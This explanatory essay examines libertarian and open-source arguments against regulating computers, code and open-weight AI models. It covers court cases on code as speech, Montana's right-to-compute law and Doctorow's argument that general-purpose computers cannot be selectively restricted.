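# Libertarian and open-source objections to governing software and computing, and how they fare against externality arguments

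## Computing as a sphere of individual freedom, and what an externality is

Libertarian and open-source objections to technology regulation are arguments against laws that limit which computers people may own, which programs they may run and what code they may publish. They come from several movements that formed around personal computers and the internet between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. These movements disagree about business, property and the state, but they all presume that what people do with a computer is their own affair, and that anyone who wants to restrict it must justify doing so. The main challenge to that presumption comes from economics. Some computing imposes costs or risks on people who never agreed to them, and a few of those risks may be so large that nobody could repair the damage.

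### Four founding texts

The programmer Richard Stallman launched the free software movement in 1983, and a year later he began work on GNU, an operating system that anyone could copy and change. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. Under the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free only if its users have four freedoms: to run it as they wish for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on their modified versions. Around 1990 the list had only three freedoms. The movement's members later noticed that they had left out the most basic one, the freedom to run the program, so they numbered it zero.

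Freedom 0 lets any person or organisation run a program on any computer for any kind of job, whatever the developer's purpose, without having to tell the developer or anyone else. The freedom to change a program also extends to hardware. If a device runs the manufacturer's modified versions of a program but won't run the owner's, the GNU Project regards that freedom as a pretence, whatever the licence allows.

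Open source split off from free software in 1998. Its founders wanted a name that would not make business executives think of giveaways, and they set up the Open Source Initiative, which uses a list of ten conditions to decide which licences may carry the label. Clause 6 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids a licence to exclude any "field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples. The clause's stated aim is modest, mainly to stop licences that shut out commercial users, whom the founders wanted in their community. The definition also bans discrimination against persons or groups, for the similarly practical reason that the widest range of contributors produces the best software.

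The cypherpunks, a loose group of cryptographers and programmers who began meeting in California in the early 1990s, cared more about privacy than about licences. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, Hughes defined privacy as the power to reveal oneself selectively. He argued that each party to a transaction remembers it and can talk about it, and that an open society should not stop them. People can therefore protect their privacy only by revealing very little, he reasoned, which requires anonymous payment and strong encryption. Because governments and corporations gain from talking about people, he did not expect them to grant privacy out of kindness, and he concluded that individuals had to write the software themselves and publish it for everyone.

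Hughes objected to laws on cryptography on both moral and practical grounds. He held that encryption is a private act that a government has no business regulating. He also argued that a law stops at the national border, while published software spreads everywhere and nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. The two objections are independent, since a person may think a government has every right to restrict a program and still doubt that it can.

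Market libertarians online usually trace their ideas to Barlow (1996), *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote it at Davos on 8 February 1996 in anger at a new US telecommunications law that, by his account, put a $250,000 penalty on swearing online. He told governments that their just powers come from the consent of the governed and that the people of the internet had never given it. He said those people would deal with real wrongs themselves, through ethics, enlightened self-interest and their own social contract. Greenberg (2016), in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, called the text a "libertarian idea" and reported that Barlow still stood by it.

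The market label fits Barlow loosely. He did boast of "the wealth of our marketplaces", but he also wrote that legal concepts of property do not apply online, and he attacked the media industries for seeking laws that would let them own speech. A libertarian who bases everything on property rights would have trouble with that. Barlow also conceded that cyberspace is not where bodies live, and that its inhabitants would go on consenting to government rule over their bodies. His claim to independence therefore depends on the effects of online activity staying online. That assumption was reasonable in a dispute about rude language, but it is much harder to make about software that runs a hospital or a power station.

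### Where the strands part

Supporters of free software and of open source endorse nearly the same programs, but for different reasons. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman imagines a program that works extremely well but is proprietary, meaning that its users may not change or share it. A pure open-source enthusiast is surprised that a closed process produced such good work, and asks for a copy. A free-software activist turns the program down and supports a project to replace it. The enthusiast values openness as a method of making better software and would give it up for a method that worked better, whereas the activist believes that users are owed it.

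The Open Source Initiative distinguishes less sharply between free software and open source. It agrees that its founders considered software freedom a practical issue more than an ideological one, but adds that many people who later adopted the term "open source" shared the free-software outlook and differed only over strategy and rhetoric. The difference still matters for regulation, because evidence that a restriction would make software safer ought to sway someone who defends openness for its results, but not necessarily someone who defends it as a right.

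Free software advocates and market libertarians differ considerably in their views of companies. In their 2001 essay *Freedom or Power?*, Kuhn and Stallman rejected the idea that developers should be free to choose any licence they like for their own code. They defined freedom as being able to make decisions that affect mainly oneself, and power as being able to make decisions that affect others more. By these definitions, a developer who forbids users to inspect or repair a program is exercising power over them, and that power comes from copyright law. Someone who believes in freedom of contract would see the same licence as an ordinary bargain that the customer could have refused.

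Stallman is not a libertarian in his general politics either. In *Why we need a state* (2013), he called businesses "terribly dangerous" and argued for a democratic state that taxes the rich more heavily and stops firms from growing too powerful to regulate. But in *Comments on Roderick Long's Article*, he wrote that free software is compatible with both social-democratic and laissez-faire views, and he welcomed the libertarian case against copyright as proof that even a strong believer in property rights need not accept copyright.

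Nobody seems to have good numbers on how many developers are libertarians. The entry *Politics* in the Jargon File, a glossary maintained by hackers, describes a "strong libertarian contingent" beside many who are aggressively apolitical. Its only safe generalisation is that hackers tend to be anti-authoritarian. These are hackers' descriptions of themselves, so they may be biased. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied the developers of Debian, a version of the GNU/Linux system, and the title of her article, *The Political Agnosticism of Free and Open Source Software* (2004), sums up her view of the whole field. OCSMag (2019) found that view absurd, because a movement that changes users' rights is political in the broadest sense, but it agreed that left-wingers and right-wingers work together in these projects, though not always harmoniously.

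Survey evidence also supports this. In *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024), 53% of participants, and 49% of those paid to write code, gave high ratings to the statement that they contribute to open source because of ideology. The question did not ask which ideology. In their free answers, some respondents wrote that software should be free and others mentioned the social good, and the researchers concluded that the question needed a finer distinction. The figures show that many developers have convictions about their work, but not that those convictions include hostility to government.

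### Licences that forbid harm

These people disagree about much else, but they have mostly refused to compromise on restricting even plainly harmful uses, including when a fellow developer would impose the restriction without any government involvement.

Some developers have asked for such restrictions. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a programmer and a leading figure in the "ethical source" movement, explained in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) that traditional open source measures success by how widely software is adopted, especially by large technology companies, whereas ethical source looks at how the software affects people. Civil Software Licenses, a project with similar aims, offers terms that in effect bar the defence industry from using the code. The project acknowledges that its licences probably fail the Open Source Definition, and it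 coined the term "civil open source" to mark the difference.

The Open Source Initiative says a developer cannot stop "evil people" from using an open-source program: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Nelson (2020) made the point more gently in *How can we as a community help empower authors outside license agreements?*, a message to the Initiative's mailing list, writing that there is nothing wrong with insisting on ethical use, but the result is not open source.

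The fullest defence of this position is by Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, an essay of 2012. He made several distinct points:

1. Restrictions would not work against the worst offenders. A licence depends on the courts for its force, and a state that practises torture will ignore the licence and have the lawsuit dismissed.
2. They would multiply. People disagree about which activities are wrong, and an operating system combines hundreds of components. If one author banned meat processing and another banned military use, users would have to check every component before every task, and most would give up and buy proprietary software.
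3. Developers have no right to such control. Stallman compared general software to a pen. Someone may use a pen to write an order to torture a dissident, and the maker of the pen should still have no say over what people write.

The point about multiplying restrictions is the most persuasive, because it does not depend on harmful uses being rare or minor. But it is an argument about private licences. A statute sets one rule for everyone in a country, so it does not produce hundreds of clashing conditions. Stallman accepted that the freedom to run a program exempts nobody from the law, and he thought the law against fraud right and proper. Under both definitions, a licence may mention export controls but may not make them conditions of use. The GNU Project's reason is that one country's restrictions should not apply to people who use the program in another. Strictly read, then, the founding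 texts of free software and open source limit what developers may impose on users, and contain little about what a legislature may impose on either group. Getting from "no developer should control how software is used" to "no government should" requires further premises, some of which Hughes and Barlow supplied.

### Harm to others, and costs that fall on others

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason.

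Barlow wrote that the 1996 law insulted the dreams of Mill, among others. Kuhn and Stallman drew a line between freedom and power that is close to Mill's, though they did not cite him. Someone who wants to restrict a dangerous program can also cite Mill's principle, since it permits coercion once others come to harm. Both sides can therefore accept the principle but disagree about whether running or publishing a given program mainly affects the person who does it. They can also disagree about risk, because the principle does not specify how likely a harm must be before preventing it justifies force.

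In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. A household that heats with a wood stove pays for the wood and the stove, but its neighbours breathe the smoke, and the price of firewood does not include the harm to them. The household therefore burns more than it would if it bore the whole cost. Internalising the cost means making the household bear it, whether through a tax on firewood, a bargain with the neighbours, liability for their medical bills, or a rule about chimneys. Externalities can also be beneficial. A beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, and programmers who publish useful code help strangers who never pay them.

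Governments can apply rules ex ante, before any harm occurs, or ex post, after harm or misuse. Ex ante rules include licences, required tests and bans, such as a law that allows only certified stoves to be sold. Ex post rules let a neighbour sue for damages or a prosecutor bring a charge. Most of the writers who object to regulating computing accept ex post rules but oppose ex ante ones.

Such rules would govern general-purpose computers and open-weight models. A general-purpose computer can run any program its memory and speed allow. The same laptop can edit letters, play chess or run a virus with no change to its parts. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

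The case against regulation consists of four objections. The rights objection is that owning a computer, running programs and publishing code are exercises of property rights and free expression, so a government needs a compelling reason to interfere. Right-to-compute laws aim to protect these freedoms. The generality objection, which the writer Cory Doctorow made in a well-known talk, is that nobody can build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones, so a ban on some programs turns into control of the whole machine. The knowledge objection, pressed by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, is that regulators cannot foresee what people will do with a new tool, so the law should punish harmful uses rather than require a licence for the tool. The enforcement objection is that controlling software effectively would require surveillance and concentrated power. Established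 firms could capture that power, and these measures may do more damage than the harm they are meant to prevent.

The externality argument against these objections has two forms. The ordinary form is that people who make or run software take too little care when others bear part of the loss, so the law should put that loss back on them. The catastrophic form is that some harms would be too large for anyone to compensate and impossible to undo, so rules have to apply before the harm occurs.

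## The rights argument: owning computers and publishing code

The rights objection runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer is its owner's property, and owners may use their property as they like unless they violate someone else's rights.
2. Code expresses ideas, so people who write and publish it are speaking.
3. Property and speech are fundamental rights, so a government that restricts computers or code must meet the standard that protects those rights.

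Most of the well-known litigation over these premises has taken place in the United States, where advocates have the strict scrutiny standard in mind. This test requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that its rule is narrowly tailored, meaning roughly that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest. Courts there have accepted parts of the argument, but rarely all of it.

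### Owning the machine

Courts do not apply strict scrutiny to a rule just because it restricts how people use something they own. Since the late 1930s, federal courts have upheld most economic regulation if a legislature could rationally have believed that it served a legitimate purpose, and the challenger must prove otherwise. Governments already license or inspect other things people own, such as cars, aircraft and pesticides. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and courts sometimes order payment when a rule destroys most of a property's value. A rule that forbids one use of a laptop would rarely reduce its value that much.

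A libertarian can reply that the courts have undervalued property for ninety years and that the moral right is stronger than the legal one. Even so, the first premise makes an exception for uses that violate other people's rights, so owning a laptop is no defence for someone who uses it to shut down a hospital's network. Libertarians disagree about how much risk an owner may impose on others before any harm occurs. In court, advocates have relied mostly on free-speech arguments.

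### Encryption programs and DVDs

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it together with the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. At the time, the US government classed encryption software as a munition and treated posting code on the internet as an export, so officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

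In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to convey ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens, because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or prompt court review. The majority confined its ruling to source code as cryptographers use it, and did not hold that all software is speech.

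The Ninth Circuit panel's 1999 opinion in *Bernstein*, which advocates often cite as establishing that code is speech, is not a precedent. The court withdrew it that September when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench. The government loosened its encryption rules a few months later, and the larger bench never decided the case. Bernstein had also won in the trial court, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

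*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a sounder authority. Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the government, reasoning that code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. It added that courts must still weigh what a program does when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

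*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed that code can count as speech and still be restricted for what it does. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright statute that bans trafficking in tools for getting around copy protection. The Second Circuit agreed that a program can be speech if a person can understand it, even when its instructions are meant for a machine, but upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it. The judges reasoned that the statute targeted the program's capacity to unlock a disc, not any information it conveyed to a reader. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the government have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and that the rule not burden much more speech than necessary.

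The courts in these cases tended to accept the second premise but not the third. A court can accept that code is speech and still uphold a ban on publishing a particular program because of what the program does.

### Gun files

A more recent case also casts doubt on the second premise. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued.

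The plaintiffs lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The plaintiffs had grouped plain text files about gun laws with technical design files, and had not identified which technical files were ready to go into a printer. The judges said they could not tell from the complaint whether the code was speech. The trial court had invited the plaintiffs to add the missing facts, but they chose to stand on their complaint.

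Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by lawyers for a gun-control group with reason to read the ruling broadly, emphasises that the burden now falls on whoever claims protection for code. The Third Circuit panel also rejected the plaintiffs' broader claim that spreading information always counts as speech, and compared code to navigational charts, which courts have declined to protect. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded instead that technology companies now have a better chance of protecting their code, because the judges confirmed that some code qualifies for protection. The plaintiffs lost because of what they failed to allege, so a complaint with more detail about how designers study and discuss gun-design files might still succeed.

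The Third Circuit and *Junger* differ on when a court should consider the code's function. On 10 August 2026, Blackman and Flores asked the Supreme Court on the company's behalf to resolve the disagreement (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). By their account, code that communicates is treated as speech from the outset under *Junger*, and the government must then justify its rule, with the code's function affecting how difficult that is. The Third Circuit considers function earlier, so a publisher who cannot show that the code is expressive loses before the government has to justify anything.

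Blackman and Flores also liken the files to blueprints, because the files do not run by themselves and making a gun takes further software, hardware, materials and human judgement. The comparison is reasonable for a design that a skilled machinist must interpret. It is weaker for a file that a home printer can turn into a pistol with little skill from the owner, and it will weaken further as printers improve.

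CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional* reported that on 10 September 2026 Judge Maryellen Noreika upheld Delaware's ban on distributing gun-printing files because the plaintiffs had not shown that the code was expressive. She struck down the state's ban on printing the guns themselves, holding that it violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms. Delaware may therefore punish someone for sending the file but not for using it to make a gun at home, which shows that publishing does not always get stronger legal protection than making.

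Defense Distributed won a case over gun kits and parts in August 2026. The judge relied on the right to bear arms and on the vagueness of a federal rule, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026), so his decision does not support the argument that code is speech.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily trace who sent what to whom. It works through smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, and its developers gave up the power to alter the main ones. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use, saying that North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it.

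Six users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, sued the Treasury for sanctioning it. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the Treasury block property in which foreigners have an interest, but the court held that Tornado Cash's unalterable smart contracts were not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

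This was a victory for people who wanted to run a program, but it gives little support to the rights argument. They won because nobody owned the software, which makes the ruling an awkward basis for a theory that starts from ownership. The judges were also interpreting a statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could change the result by amending the statute.

The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the mixer's founders, bears more directly on the freedom to publish. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors accused him of conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They alleged that he had knowingly helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him of the licensing offence and deadlocked on the other two counts,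 which prosecutors asked to retry in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* quotes Storm calling this another attempt to "make writing code a crime".

Storm also asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, partly because he said his conviction would criminalise publishing software. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reported that she did not rule at a hearing in April 2026. Free speech hardly came up at the hearing, where the lawyers argued about what Storm had done. His side said that maintaining a lawful tool does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. The prosecution said he had helped money launderers and profited from them.

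If the prosecutors are right, the case is about running a business, and someone who published the same code and then stopped working on it would be in a different position. Storm's supporters doubt that this distinction will last, because many open-source developers maintain their programs for years and know that some users are criminals. The jury's split verdict is also uncomfortable for anyone who accepts punishing harm after the fact but opposes rules imposed in advance, because the jurors could not agree on whether Storm had conspired in actual crimes and convicted him only of operating without a licence.

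### Weights that nobody wrote

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text that they had written and that other programmers could read. With an AI model, by contrast, developers write the training code, but an automated process sets the weights, often billions of them. Nobody chooses the weights individually or can read them as a programmer reads source code, although researchers have partial methods for finding out what some of them do.

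The law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the code cases do not extend to model weights. Courts protected source code because people use it to communicate with other people, whereas weights are for machines to run. Peter Salib made a similar argument about model outputs in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). When a model generates a paragraph, he reasoned, no human is communicating its contents, so a law limiting dangerous outputs need not pass strict scrutiny.

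Other scholars base the free-speech claim on the audience's interests. In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), Jane Bambauer argued that data deserves First Amendment protection because people learn from it, even if a machine collected it. Her argument predates open-weight models but suits them better than *Junger* does, since people download weights to study them and build on what they contain. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the law should generally protect what AI programs write because users have a right to read it and to speak with its help, even though the programs themselves have no rights. A person who loses access to a model can make this argument whether or not anyone can read the weights.

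A 1983 Supreme Court decision supports the idea that tools of speech need protection. The Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of paper and ink, although neither expresses anything. But the justices objected mainly because the tax singled out the press, and newspapers still pay ordinary taxes. A ban on models that criticise the government would resemble the Minnesota tax, or be worse. A law that restricted models because they can help someone break into computers or make a pathogen would be more like the statute in *Corley*, and would probably face intermediate scrutiny even if a court decided that weights are speech.

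Under the Third Circuit's approach, a publisher would have to show how people use the weights to express something. A laboratory that released a model with a paper and tools for studying it could perhaps show this, but a person who uploaded only a copy of the weights would find it harder. Under either approach, the government would have less freedom to restrict the paper than the weights, because an explanation of how to train a model is plainly speech. The speech argument is therefore stronger for knowledge about AI than for working systems, which are the subject of most disputes over open-weight models.

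### Montana's right to compute

In April 2025, Montana's legislature gave computer owners the strong protection that federal courts deny to property in general. The *Right to Compute Act* (2025), also known as SB 212, begins with a finding that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression also embody a fundamental right to own and use technological tools.

Section 3 contains the right itself. Government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". That is strict scrutiny in all but name, but two phrases in the section could weaken it:

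- The protection covers only "lawful purposes". If the legislature makes a purpose illegal, the state can argue that the section no longer applies to it.
- The section describes the restrictions it limits as ones that infringe fundamental rights to property and free expression. This may be a comment on all such restrictions, or it may be a condition that a challenger has to prove. If it is a condition, the act adds little to the constitutional rights that Montanans already had.

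The definition of computational resources is extremely broad, covering any tool, system or infrastructure, digital or analogue, that facilitates computation or the storage, transmission or use of information. Its examples include hardware, sensors, platforms, cryptography and machine learning. Read literally, it also covers slide rules and filing cabinets, as well as data centres. The definition of government actions is broad too, and explicitly includes permits and tests, the ex ante rules that libertarians most dislike.

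However, the act binds only state and local government. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or add an exception. It most firmly constrains agencies, counties and cities, because they cannot change state law themselves.

The legislature also listed four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI has a risk management policy
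- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or stopping nuisances that data centres create

The leading right-to-compute statute lists interests compelling enough to justify restricting computers, and three of them are plainly about externalities. A data centre's cooling fans can keep neighbours awake, a person shown in a deepfake never agreed to it, and people who depend on an electricity grid have no say in how carefully its operator uses AI. Fraud is slightly different, because the victim takes part in the transaction, though on false information. The statute thus allows restrictions on computers to prevent harm to outsiders. The list is also open-ended, so a state could argue that preventing a pandemic or a major cyberattack is just as compelling, and a judge would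 very likely agree.

Montana's act mainly shifts the burden of proof. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), a James Madison Institute essay by Taylor Barkley, who works on technology policy at the Abundance Institute, says the law "shifts the burden onto the government". A challenger ordinarily has to show that a regulation is irrational, but in Montana the government now has to show that its rule is necessary and that nothing milder would work.

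A county can measure the noise from a data centre that is too loud. But a government that wants to prevent something that has never happened can offer only experiments, forecasts and the opinions of experts, who may disagree. Nobody knows yet whether Montana's courts would accept such evidence as showing that a rule is "demonstrably necessary". If they would not, the act would permit rules against familiar nuisances but block rules against far worse harms that have never happened.

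### How the shutdown requirement disappeared

Montana's act imposes one duty on private parties. An organisation that lets a "critical" AI system control critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The duty is light. The organisation develops the policy after it deploys the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act names no agency to review the policy and sets no penalty for lacking one. It also defines a critical system as one that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", but does not define that phrase.

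An earlier version of the bill required "shutdown capabilities" where the final version requires "a risk management policy", as the amended title on the last page of the enrolled bill shows. The earlier requirement was stronger because an inspector can test whether operators can switch a system off, whereas a policy may not affect what they do.

Some of the law's supporters seem to have missed the change. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, credited Montana with requiring an annual risk review and a shutdown mechanism that returns control to humans within a reasonable time. The enacted text contains neither, so the Mackinac Center was probably describing an earlier draft. Its mistake suggests that the law's supporters would not have objected to a shutdown requirement. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, likewise say lawmakers can require precautions such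 as human override mechanisms without undermining the right.

### Imitators and backers

In August 2025, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, adopted a *Right to Compute Act* that copies Montana's standard and its four compelling interests but leaves out the duty on infrastructure operators. The model counts getting those operators to write a risk policy as a compelling interest but does not require them to write one. Barkley and Chinault say that the leading laws and proposals pair the right with focused safeguards. That is true of Montana's act and, by their account, of pending bills in Ohio and South Carolina, but ALEC's model lacks such safeguards.

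New Hampshire considered two right-to-compute measures, and neither became law. CACR 6 was a proposed constitutional amendment under which the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Its summary mentioned no exception for compelling interests. The House killed it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026). The New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the right to compute* (2026), or HB 1124, was closer to ALEC's model and based the right on privacy as well as property and expression. A House committee backed it 15–0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March. The Senate voted on it in May, and the bill ended in interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

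Barkley and Chinault surveyed the states while HB 1124 was still pending and found only one right-to-compute law in force, Montana's. Ohio's bill had had four hearings by early 2026, and the Mackinac Center reported that nearly all speakers supported it. Opponents testified about the water that data centres use, an ordinary externality, and did not dispute the general principle.

Several facts support the obvious criticism that the movement speaks of individual liberty while serving the technology industry. NetChoice, a trade association of leading internet businesses, urged New Hampshire to pass HB 1124. In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, its policy director, Hedger (2026), praised the strict scrutiny standard as a protection against regulations so costly to comply with that they amount to bans. The model act, which ALEC promoted in a policy toolkit in March 2026, protects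 cloud computing and data-centre infrastructure as well as home computers, as Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) noted. When Barkley and Chinault explain what would count as an infringement, they start with a family that needs approval to run a home server, but the actual bill they cite there is California's SB 1047, which they concede was meant to reach only the largest AI developers.

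None of this shows that the principle is wrong. Companies can support a law that also benefits hobbyists, and Montana's list of compelling interests gives a data centre's neighbours a basis for seeking restrictions. The stronger objection is that the right protects people only against government. Section 5 of Montana's act preserves intellectual property law, and the act leaves federal statutes in place, including the one that stopped Corley from publishing DeCSS. Manufacturers may still sell devices that refuse to run modified software. A market libertarian would accept that, but a free-software activist would object that a right to compute which allows such locks protects a device's maker better than its buyer.

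## The generality argument: why forbidding some programs means controlling the machine

The generality objection concerns the locks that manufacturers put on their devices, which Montana's act still allows. Cory Doctorow set out the objection at a hackers' congress in Berlin in December 2011. It is a claim about engineering, so a person can accept it without believing in any right to own a computer.

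### Doctorow's argument

Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Legislators who are not engineers rely on a rule of thumb. They can order a feature removed from a complicated, specialised product without ruining it, since a car without a hands-free phone is still a car. They can't do the same to something simple and general. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but nobody knows how to make a wheel that works only for honest drivers.
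2. A computer looks like the car but is really like the wheel. Banning a program seems to remove one feature, yet the machine will carry out any instructions that someone loads into it.
3. Engineers therefore build the nearest substitute, a complete computer with extra software that watches what the owner runs and stops some of it. Companies may sell it as an "appliance", but nothing has been taken out.
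4. Owners would delete that software if they could, so it has to hide from them or resist them. Criminals and governments can then use the same hiding places.
5. When the ban fails anyway, its supporters conclude that it did not go far enough. They ask for further laws against opening the lock, explaining how to open it, and hosting the explanation.

Doctorow thought copyright was a minor first fight. He expected stronger industries to make the same demand about radios, self-driving cars, 3D printers and machines that work with genes, and he conceded that some future programs would frighten even him. His argument therefore allows for harmful software, but it depends on his prediction that bans on programs will be "wholly ineffective". That is a much stronger claim than that some people will evade the bans and that the bans will have unpleasant effects.

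An early reply, *Not a war on computing*, came from EFF-Austin, a Texas digital rights group that Doctorow had once directed. It argued that the real trend was for data and heavy processing to move from people's desks into the cloud, meaning other companies' data centres. It also argued that cars and aircraft need code signing, a check that software carries an approved cryptographic signature before it runs. Few people would want the car behind them to run braking software that a stranger had modified.

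### What the mathematics proves

Two results in the theory of computing support Doctorow's second step. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other if it receives a description of the other machine as input. This property, called universality, makes a computer general-purpose. It also makes bans on particular programs hard to enforce, because one program can run another. A computer that blocks a forbidden program may still start a harmless-looking interpreter, which then reads the forbidden program as data and runs it.

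Henry Gordon Rice published the second result in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program prints a forbidden message. Take any program, P, and write a new one that runs P, discards its output, and prints the forbidden message once P stops. The new program prints the message only if P stops. The checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for all programs.

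Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but an imperfect filter can still be useful. Spam filters and virus scanners make mistakes every day and still save people a lot of trouble. A filter can also avoid ever approving a bad program by rejecting everything it cannot verify, though it will then reject many good programs too. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, though far too many for anyone to check.

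The more serious problem with filters is that people can deliberately exploit their mistakes. Someone can alter a program until it passes the filter, then give the working version to everybody else. Doctorow described this happening in the 1980s, when skilled programmers removed the copy protection from software and less skilled people copied the result. A leaky filter may therefore prevent a lot of harm if most of it comes from casual users who give up easily, but much less if one determined person can do most of the damage or share the workaround.

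Apple's iPhone complicates the claim that such locks make everyone less secure. It is a general-purpose computer that, by default, runs only software Apple has signed, as Doctorow's third step describes. But the lock also keeps out malicious programs, and many people buy the phone partly for that reason. The lock's effect on security depends on whose interests it serves and whether the owner can turn it off.

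Doctorow's forecasts about other locks had mixed results. He warned that new start-up software for PCs would restrict them to approved operating systems. But Microsoft's original certification rules for ordinary Windows 8 PCs required manufacturers to let owners turn the restriction off, and Linux still runs on most PCs. His forecast about radios was more accurate. US regulators required manufacturers of Wi-Fi equipment to stop users from changing the radio's frequencies and power, and in 2016 the router company TP-Link complied by blocking all outside software on some of its routers. The regulator had not required that, but locking the whole device was simpler than locking one part of it. In a settlement that August, TP-Link agreed to work on supporting outside software again.

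### Copy protection

Film studios sued Eric Corley under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work or to supply others with tools for doing so. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, such as for repairing some devices, but these generally cover only the act of circumvention and not the supply of tools. A farmer may therefore be allowed to unlock a tractor even though nobody is allowed to sell the farmer the program that does it.

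Companies soon used the section against products that had little to do with copying films. Lexmark sued a maker of chips for cheaper printer cartridges, and Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued a rival over a remote control. Both lost on appeal in 2004, but they had shown how easily companies could use a rule about copying to sue makers of compatible parts.

Sony BMG's music CDs of 2005 are the best evidence for Doctorow's fourth step. When a customer played one of the discs on a Windows PC, it installed XCP, a program that interfered with copying. XCP also installed a rootkit, software that hides things from the computer's operating system. The rootkit hid every file whose name began with a certain string of characters, no matter who had put the file there. Mark Russinovich, a security researcher, discovered it on his computer and published his findings on 31 October 2005.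 Within two weeks, criminals were giving their malware names that began with the same string so that XCP would hide it. Sony recalled the discs, but its first web-based uninstaller created another vulnerability, which let any website run programs on the customer's computer.

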